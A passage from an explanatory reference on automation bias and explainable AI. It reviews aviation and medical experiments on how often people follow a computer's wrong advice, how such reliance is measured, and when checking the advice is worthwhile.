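Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed, compared with 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so the weight is positive and bleeding counts in favour of the diagnosis. If 30% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetric, compared with 60% of other lesions, the ratio is 0.5, so the weight is negative and asymmetry counts against the diagnosis. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that applies the same approach to images. In one demonstration, users can see the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

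In experiments, Le and colleagues found that people decided more accurately with this kind of display than with recommendations, although under-reliance rose slightly.

Tim Miller bases his argument on research into how experts make decisions. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show a doctor what counts against her idea, and a critique can do that without making her read about every other option.

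Reading the evidence also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. Tim Miller accepts this and recommends his approach for decisions that are important and infrequent enough for people to spend time on them. He acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations may also ignore evidence.

Evaluative AI can still narrow the decision before the doctor begins. In the skin example, the system starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights three. If the right one is among the other four, balanced evidence about the highlighted three will not help her, and she may never think to look further.

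### Explanations for the wrong reader

Programmers often write what users see on the screen. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 graduate students, many of whom had already worked in data science or software engineering. In a task of about eight hours, each student had to explain a hypothetical device that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The students had to produce general information about the device, such as a nurse might need, and an explanation of an individual result, such as a patient might take home.

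Every student received a written policy that required plain language. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the policy's length and stated purpose, and students assessed their own compliance. In the second, compliance affected their grades.

Most students wrote for people like themselves. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of individual results highlighted the parts of the eye image that had influenced the model, but almost half of the individual explanations did not say what the highlighting meant. One student printed the raw SHAP values for the top row of pixels, which is only a list of numbers. The researchers judged that people without machine learning expertise probably couldn't understand 88% of the students' solutions. About a fifth of the explanations meant for patients used medical terms such as "microaneurysms" without explaining them. Only four individual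 explanations met the policy's reading level, which was US eighth grade (age 13 or 14).

The policy's wording made little difference. Grading improved compliance with most of the policy's requirements, but the explanations remained about as hard to understand. Grading also helped students write about the device's place in medical care, especially in the general information, probably because the rubric made them consider misuse and harm.

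One of the better handouts told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can lead to blindness. It advised an urgent visit to an eye specialist. Even the best handouts contained more information than the clinicians the researchers consulted would have wanted.

The 88% figure reflects researchers' judgement, and they did not test the explanations on nurses or patients. The students also had little training in writing for such readers and probably knew less about medicine than a commercial team would. Still, attending lectures on explaining models and reading a policy that asked for plain language were not enough.

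### What do clinicians ask for?

Designers can also start by asking the people who will use the system. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, listed 20 things that an explanation of a diagnosis might contain, including the findings that contradict it, other possible diagnoses, similar cases and the system's certainty. Experienced paediatricians rated how important each would be in situations such as when the system agreed with them and when it did not. The researchers then developed reusable screen designs and tested them in a mock-up. One design shows the findings that support and contradict a diagnosis, and another shows how certain the system is. A single screen can therefore combine several of the formats in the table, although each addition gives a busy doctor more to read.

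Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The clinicians valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar situations, and wanted them to be clear, plausible and useful for deciding what to do next. Explanations were important for establishing trust in a new tool but mattered less as people became familiar with it. A screen that suits new users may therefore become a nuisance as they gain experience with the tool.

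The interviewers also showed the clinicians an alert that had correctly predicted a patient's deterioration, along with explanations from two methods. The main factor in one explanation matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while none of the factors in the other did. Such conflicts did not worry the clinicians much, provided the alert was accurate. This is reasonable if they treat an alert mainly as a prompt to examine the patient. But all the alerts in these scenarios were accurate, and a nurse on the ward doesn't know whether an alert is accurate when the alarm sounds. If it is false, a plausible explanation may keep her looking for a problem that isn't there.

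### A conversation or a dashboard?

Designers who can't predict what a user will want to know can let her choose. A dashboard offers several kinds of explanation on one screen or in tabs. A conversational assistant lets her ask for them, so she doesn't have to know which chart has the answer.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversational and non-conversational explanations in an experiment with 306 people, who judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the system's prediction with its explanations and could change their minds. The conversational version brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. People over-relied on the system with both versions, and did so more when a language model powered the conversation. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which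 people believe they understand the system better than they do. If so, the ease of conversation is part of the problem, because fluent answers leave people feeling they have nothing more to ask.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested both kinds of interface on people with healthcare backgrounds, using the same heart disease model and explanation methods for each. They recruited ten participants but excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct, so the results can only be suggestive.

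The assistant and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants had to name the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the assistant. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, probably because the dashboard displayed both rankings close together. Participants found the assistant clearer and easier to use, but typically trusted the two equally. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two. Some complaints were unrelated to either format. For example, one participant pointed out that Estonian doctors measure cholesterol in different units from those on the screen, so they would have to convert the figures to interpret them.

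The assistant's language model chooses which explanation method to run but never receives the results. Ordinary software displays them in a fixed template, so the language model can pick the wrong method but can't misreport a number. One participant still thought that the predictions came from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model behind the chat, when they came from a small decision tree. Someone who makes this mistake may judge the predictions by how well the chatbot writes.

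## What is automation bias, and what causes it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Research on it grew out of aviation. Pilots, unlike the doctors who ignored their programs, used automation on every flight and sometimes failed to notice when it was wrong.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong automated advice. A pharmacist makes an omission error if she dispenses a dangerous combination of drugs because her software gave no alert, and a commission error if she withholds a safe drug because of a false alert.

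### The operator's leftover task

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why people might be poor at supervising machines. She was a psychologist who studied process plants, such as nuclear reactors. Designers of these plants automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, including noticing when the automation failed.

Bainbridge's first argument was about attention. Experiments going back to Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

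Her second argument would apply even to an operator who never got tired. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator can, then asks the operator to check those decisions. He cannot repeat the calculation in time, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If he disagrees with it, he has no good way to tell whether he or the computer is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is a fair description when the person and the machine have the same information and the machine uses it better. It is too strong for decision support in general, because a doctor can often see something in the patient that nobody entered into the computer.

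Supervising also weakens the skills it requires. After months of watching, an operator who used to run the plant by hand becomes less skilled at it and no longer has an up-to-date understanding of what the plant is doing. He needs that skill and understanding most when something goes wrong and he has to take over.

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested how well people catch an automated system's failures. In 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, volunteers in the constant group were catching far fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than those in the variable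 group.

When monitoring was their only task, the volunteers caught the failures efficiently under both conditions, so they were able to monitor well, at least for half an hour. They did it badly when other tasks needed their attention and the machine's steady behaviour gave them no reason to look up. Bainbridge had already warned that if designers made machines fail more often to keep people alert, operators would stop trusting the machines.

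### Students on simulated flights

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in the 1990s. They defined it as the omission and commission errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats this definition as the standard one. It attributes the errors to mental shortcuts, a cause that other researchers dispute.

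It also requires that the user had access to evidence that the machine was wrong. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments contradict it, but not if he has no other information. Jovchevski and colleagues would also exclude errors by people with an unreasonable workload. That suits their purpose of deciding when operators are to blame, but it is awkward for anyone studying the causes of automation bias, because workload may be one of them.

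Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without computer help. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes the design. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

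Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses to the other 88 events** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
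| **Events missed when the aid was silent (of 6)** | 2.4 (41%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| **Wrong instructions followed (of 6)** | 3.9 (65%) | – |
| **Correct responses to all 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row is the strongest evidence that the aid caused errors, because both groups faced the same six events. The 3% makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were, because the researchers counted any button press on those events as noticing, even a wrong one. On the ordinary events, the unaided students responded correctly only 82% of the time. But the same lenient scoring applied to both groups, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

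The 65% has no such comparison because students without the aid received no wrong instructions. Students with the aid varied widely in how many of the six wrong instructions they followed, and almost a quarter followed all of them.

Overall, the students with the aid still did better. But their 88.7 correct responses were barely more than the 88 the aid would have achieved alone, even though they had gauges in front of them that they knew were infallible.

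### The engine fire that wasn't

The companion study of professional pilots matters more, because students taking part for course credit have little reason to be careful. The pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. During the flight, the computer falsely reported a fire.

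According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet they evidently knew the right procedure, because in a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues add in *Automation Bias* that pilots describing how they had decided were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who believes he saw a second sign of fire will not think that he relied on the computer alone. Asking people how carefully they checked is therefore a poor way to measure automation bias.

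Every pilot in the false-fire test had the computer, so the test does not show how many would have shut down the engine without it. In an earlier simulator study by Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani, 75% of crews shut down an engine when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist. Some crews would therefore have made the mistake even without the automated checklist.

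Jovchevski and colleagues report that in one of Mosier's studies, more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones.

### Not looking or not believing?

A commission error can happen in at least two ways. The pilot may never look at the gauges, or he may look, see that they contradict the computer and follow the computer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, and the second strong automation bias, which they regard as deference to the machine.

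Skitka tried to separate the two by removing the need to look for information. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a damaged twin-engine aircraft. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. In each of 18 versions of the problem, the students learned how reliable the computer and the gauges each were and how far away the nearest airport was, then chose which engine to shut down.

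On average they showed no preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator happened mainly because people failed to check, not because they discounted what they had seen.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the test was easy because the students read both reliabilities as percentages in a paragraph, with no plane to fly and no alarm flashing. The average also hid differences between them. Across the 18 choices, some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, so a minority may well discount contrary evidence even when it is plainly in view.

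The distinction between weak and strong leaves out a third way to make the error, which is to look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, just as Bainbridge's operators could copy numbers into a log without noticing them. Someone recording eye movements would count this as a check.

### Four rival causes

Mosier and Skitka's own explanation is that automation bias saves effort. People take the easiest route to a decision that seems good enough, and following the computer is easier than comparing five indicators. The imaginary engine problem supports this, because the preference for the computer disappeared when checking took no effort.

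Another explanation is that people treat the computer as an authority, expecting it to be more capable than they are and deferring to it when they disagree. The strength of the evidence for this depends on the task. Jovchevski and colleagues describe early work by Skitka's group in which belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted whether people would follow advice that contradicted the available facts. In a later study the link was fairly weak. All the facts were easy to see in the early work, and Skitka's group argued that attention and effort matter more when information is harder to get. If that is right, effort largely determines whether people look for the information, and belief in the machine affects how they use what they find.

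*Aviation Today* suggests that self-doubt might produce the same behaviour. A pilot who has not been following the flight closely may assume that he has missed something and the computer has not, even if he does not think highly of computers.

Trust is hard to measure in these experiments. The students with the aid estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so as a group they did not overrate it. Students who thought it gave more bad instructions tended to follow fewer of the bad ones. But a student who follows a bad instruction without checking never finds out that it was bad, and will remember the aid as more accurate. The errors may therefore have caused the good opinion of the aid rather than resulted from it.

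A third explanation is shared responsibility. People often work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the team. In the 1999 experiment, students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would be perfect). They reported this feeling after the flights, though, so some may have come up with it afterwards to explain their behaviour.

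If responsibility spreads so easily, adding a second person might not help. Skitka's group compared 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because each co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems during the flights, which left less attention for catching errors. The researchers also added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, which made no difference either. Students whose training described automation bias followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of 6, compared with 3.8 for those with the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

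The fourth explanation is divided attention. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people who trust a machine shift their attention to other tasks, which is often a good use of it. The 1993 experiment fits this explanation, since the volunteers missed failures only when they had something else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey also found that bias tends to be greater when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis.

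David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review found automation bias even in people with a single task, such as looking for cancer in an X-ray or interpreting a heart tracing, so multitasking isn't necessary for it. Lyell and Coiera suspected that the difficulty of verifying the output may matter too. A pilot can check a gauge at a glance, but a radiologist who wants to check a computer's reading has to read the whole image again.

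These explanations overlap, and all of them may apply to one person within an hour. Experimental support is stronger for effort and attention than for trust and responsibility, partly because researchers can vary the workload or the position of a gauge but mostly have to ask people about the other two.

### When is checking worth it?

Failing to check, which all four explanations treat as a fault, may also be a sensible decision, because checking takes time and most advice is right. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer's help made performance worse, because the operators still worked out the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

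A simple calculation shows when a check pays for itself. Let p be the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that checking finds an error if there is one, L the loss from acting on an error and c the cost of checking. A user gains on average by checking when:

(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose a mistaken stock order takes a warehouse manager 100 minutes to fix. A check takes her 2 minutes and finds 70% of mistakes. If the system is right 95% of the time, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5 minutes, which is more than the 2 minutes it takes, so she should check. If the system is right 98% of the time, each check saves an average of 1.4 minutes, so she should not. The break-even point is just over 97%.

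With the better system, the manager accepts every piece of wrong advice, so a researcher would record an over-reliance rate of 100%, even though she is saving time. Over 100 orders, she loses 200 minutes to the system's two mistakes. If she checked every order, she would lose an average of 260 minutes, 200 to checking and 60 to mistakes she missed.

The answer depends heavily on L. If a mistake loses 1,000 minutes, checking saves time until the system is right more than 99.7% of the time. It also matters who bears the loss. If warehouse staff do most of the work of correcting a bad order and the manager spends only 20 minutes on it, she gains nothing by checking even when the system is right only 95% of the time, though the company would gain. Mosier and colleagues found that airline pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check and less likely to make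 errors. This fits the formula, since a pilot who feels accountable has more to lose. But when the researchers tried to make pilots feel accountable, the attempt had no significant effect, so perhaps careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

In the aviation studies, the students' gauges were infallible, so d was close to 1 for anyone who looked. With instructions that were right 94% of the time, a glance was worthwhile if an error was at least 17 times as bad as the effort of glancing. An error had almost no consequences for the students, so by this standard some of them may have been quite rational not to look. The pilots are harder to excuse, because shutting down a healthy engine in flight could be far more than 17 times as bad as the effort of a glance. Delay is dangerous if the fire is real, which makes checking riskier, but the pilots said afterwards that confirming the fire would have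 been safer.

The formula also doesn't justify following the computer after seeing an infallible gauge contradict it, because the work of checking is already done.

### Why a good average can mislead

The calculation used one value of p for every order, but errors usually cluster. Suppose the warehouse system gives 1,000 recommendations and 980 are right, the same 98% accuracy at which checking was not worthwhile. Only 2 of the 900 recommendations for ordinary weeks are wrong, compared with 18 of the 100 made after a competitor closes or a supplier fails.

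A check saves the manager less than ten seconds on average in an ordinary week, but 12.6 minutes in an unusual one. If she checks only the unusual recommendations, she spends 200 minutes and saves 1,260. If she had relied on the 98% average, she would not have checked any of them.

She can do this only if she recognises the unusual weeks. Experience may not help, since a long run of good advice teaches her about ordinary conditions. Even if its errors didn't cluster, a system that is right 98% of the time would have a 36% chance of getting 50 recommendations in a row right, so she could easily check 50, find nothing wrong and decide that it never makes mistakes. If she then stops checking, she won't collect the evidence that might change her mind.

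Errors can also cluster where the person is bad at finding them. If a sales report is misleading, it may mislead both the system and the manager who uses it to check the system. Suppose that her chance of finding an error in an unusual week falls from 70% to 10%. A check then takes 2 minutes but saves only 1.8, so it is no longer worth making, even though 18% of the advice is wrong. She needs a different source of information, because looking harder at the same report won't help.

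### How researchers measure it

Accepting wrong advice does not prove automation bias, as the paper-checklist crews showed. Each measure needs its own comparison.

| Measure | What researchers count | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission errors** | Problems missed when the system was silent | People facing the same problems without the system |
| **Wrong-advice acceptance** | Wrong recommendations that people follow | How often people make the same mistake without advice |
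| **Switches from right to wrong** | Right answers that people give up after wrong advice | How often people change right answers without any advice |
| **Weight of advice** | How far an estimate moves towards the advice | How far estimates move on a second look without advice |

Switches come closest to showing that the advice caused the error, because each person's earlier answer serves as the comparison. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this method with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The switch rate was about 7%. Some of those switches might have happened without the AI, since people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, and the experts never repeated the task unaided.

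The denominator matters as much here as it does for over-reliance. In the 100 invented cases from the start of this reference, a user accepted 12 of 20 wrong recommendations. Suppose she had already reached the same wrong answer in 5 of those 20 cases, all among the 12 she accepted, and the right answer in the other 15. She then switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7 cases, which is 7% of all cases, 35% of those with wrong advice and 47% of the 15 in which she started with the right answer. The 47% best describes how easily bad advice sways her, while the 7% is a better guide to how much harm it does.

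Asking people for a diagnosis first also makes them think about the case before they see the system's advice, which most users of a real system do not have to do. The method may therefore underestimate automation bias in ordinary use. Researchers can avoid this by giving the same cases to a separate group without advice, but then they cannot tell which individuals changed their minds.

For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far people move:

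weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first estimate, below 0 if she moves away from the advice, and above 1 if she overshoots it.

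Giving advice a high weight is not necessarily a bias. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the pathologists' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. They interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has been given. But they also cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5, which means moving about halfway toward the advice, is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent. Most people move only about 30% of the way. Whether the pathologists gave the AI too much weight depends on how accurate it was compared with them.

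## How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

In experiments, clinicians have followed a computer's wrong advice anywhere from almost never to most of the time. The studies differ in their tasks, their participants and how they calculate the rate. Some researchers divide by all cases, others only by the cases where the advice was wrong.

### Early estimates

Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed the early evidence in 2012, including at least five medical studies that measured how often doctors gave up a right answer after a system gave them a wrong one. According to Rosbach and colleagues, the rates ranged from 6% to 11%. Most of the tasks did not involve images and had a few fixed options, such as prescribing a drug or not.

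Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, not the share of doctors who follow the wrong advice. If doctors would get 20 out of 100 cases wrong on their own, they would get about 25 wrong with wrong advice. If they would get 50 wrong on their own, they would get 63 wrong.

Other early studies looked at software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi, Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues found that when the software failed to mark a cancer, people using it were more likely to miss that cancer than people reading the same films without it. In a 2013 analysis, Povyakalo and colleagues found that such software helped weaker readers with easy cancers but made the best readers worse at difficult ones, two effects that would not have shown up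 in an average over all the readers.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more recent eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The comparison is good because the same people looked for the same cancers, but the group was small and the researchers deliberately chose a set of examinations with many AI errors.

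### Does experience help?

In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the effect of wrong ratings instead of missing marks. As Sánchez describes the experiment, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

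*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans. They read the scans once without AI and once with AI findings, some of which were false.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion** | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
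| **Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion** | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| **Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI** | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| **Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding** | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The mammogram figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so the 60-point drop in inexperienced radiologists' accuracy combines the gain from right suggestions with the loss from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points.

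Readers also assessed the brain scans without the AI. Compared with those readings, the AI's false findings clearly swayed the inexperienced readers but had no measured effect on the very experienced ones. But for the scans with false findings, each group contributed only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. An aneurysm may also be easier to check than a BI-RADS rating, because the reader can see whether the marked artery bulges, whereas choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is more a matter of degree.

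*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents, doctors in specialist training, assessed breast images alongside a language model's estimate of cancer risk. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of assessments when the estimate was right and 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among residents early in their training and stayed about the same among advanced ones. Experience seems to protect against wrong advice, but even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

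### Forty-four doctors with AI training

In those experiments, everyone saw the AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in which Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues let doctors decide whether to look at it. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

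The researchers randomly divided the doctors into two groups of 22. One group had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The researchers planted errors in the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

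Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

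These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the other three must have averaged 28 points. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably even larger among doctors who read a flawed recommendation.

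The trial can't show whether AI training works because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or 30.

### Would any wrong information do this?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu objected that wrong information from any source would have lowered the doctors' scores. If so, the trial shows that bad advice leads to bad diagnoses, but not that doctors trust machines too much. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups knew that their advice came from ChatGPT.

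A better test would add at least two groups working on the same cases. One would get no advice, and the other would get the same flawed recommendations, word for word, under the name of an experienced colleague. Suppose that doctors scored 80% with no advice, 70% with the colleague's flawed advice and 66% with ChatGPT's (invented figures). Wrong advice from ChatGPT would then lower scores by 14 points, with ten due to wrong advice in general and four due to the belief that a machine had produced it.

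Sánchez describes a separate experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent in both groups. This supports the objection, though it is only one experiment.

However, changing only the name on the advice doesn't test every difference between ChatGPT and a colleague. ChatGPT can write a fluent, complete argument for every case within seconds, while a busy colleague might offer one sentence. If that fluency helps persuade doctors, an experiment that presents ChatGPT's text as a colleague's won't measure its effect.

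The remedy depends on why doctors follow wrong advice. If they trust machines in particular too much, teaching them about the faults of machines might help. If they trust any confident adviser too much, they need a better way to check advice from any source.

### Giving up a right answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares the answers of 46 physicians with and without a language model's help. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians therefore followed the wrong advice in about a third of these cases, although the confidence interval is wide (roughly a fifth to a half).

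When the physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians were almost twice as likely to switch to a correct answer as to a wrong one, so they can't have been accepting the model's advice blindly. But they were much worse at telling good advice from bad when it came with a supporting citation.

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
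|---|---|---|
| **No citation** | 34% | 8% |
| **Citation** | 77% | 65% |

The physicians were about four times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice when it came without a citation. When it came with one, they accepted most of the right advice and most of the wrong advice. They may have taken the citation to mean that somebody had already checked the answer. The cited answers may also have been more plausible in themselves, which would explain part of the difference.

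*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* allows a similar calculation. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, saw an AI system's recommendation for each, and could then change their answers. The advice corrected far more errors than it caused, but clinicians changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. In 33 of these cases, the AI's recommendation had matched the clinician's correct first answer, so wrong advice can explain only the other 13.

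Those 13 are 1% of all the assessments. But the published counts imply that clinicians started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice only 41 to 46 times, so they followed the wrong advice in about 30% of those cases. This is close to the rate among the 46 physicians.

In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors classified fatty deposits in the arteries of the neck. With a language model's help, they changed a correct classification to an incorrect one in 33 of 800 readings (4.1%), mostly in borderline categories. This figure has the same denominator problem, because the 800 readings include those in which the model was right and there was no wrong advice to follow.

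In the ear study, professors accepted 66% of the recommendations that contradicted them, while senior residents accepted 84% and junior residents 80%. But when professors rejected a recommendation, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

### Deadlines

Rosbach and colleagues had their pathology experts estimate half of the image patches under a time limit. Under time pressure, the experts did not switch from right to wrong more often, but they relied more on the AI, and when they accepted a wrong estimate from it, their answers were further from the truth.

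Suppose that 30% of the cells in a patch are tumour cells, an expert initially estimates 30%, and the AI suggests 60%. She might settle on 42% if she has plenty of time and 50% if she is in a hurry. If the researchers count anything above 40% as wrong, each answer counts as one error, although the first is off by 12 percentage points and the second by 20. A doctor who uses the percentage to choose a treatment may well care about the difference.

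Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who felt confident in their unaided estimates, but those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Confidence after seeing advice may be a poor sign that someone has checked it, because agreeing with the advice can make a person feel sure.

Other experiments on time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

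### A worthless classification

Doctors can sometimes find out from their own patients that advice is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments to test whether doctors would, with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors.

Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or "lowly sensitive" to an experimental drug. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and then saw whether that patient recovered.

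The classification was worthless because it made no difference to a patient's chance of recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

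| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: patients treated** | 89% | 56% | – |
| **Experiment 1: effectiveness rating** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Experiment 2: patients treated** | 78% | 37% | – |
| **Experiment 2: effectiveness rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own decisions made the mistake harder to discover. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and about 16 of those treated would recover. To see that the treatment hadn't helped, the doctor had to notice that four or five of the six or seven untreated patients would also recover. In the other group, the average doctor treated 11 patients, of whom about 8 would recover. A doctor who counted recoveries after treatment, instead of comparing rates, would see twice as many in the first group and conclude that the AI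 was right.

The ratings suggest that many doctors made this kind of mistake. For "highly sensitive" patients, the average rating in both experiments was close to 70, the percentage who recovered after treatment. The doctors may have paid little attention to the patients they left untreated.

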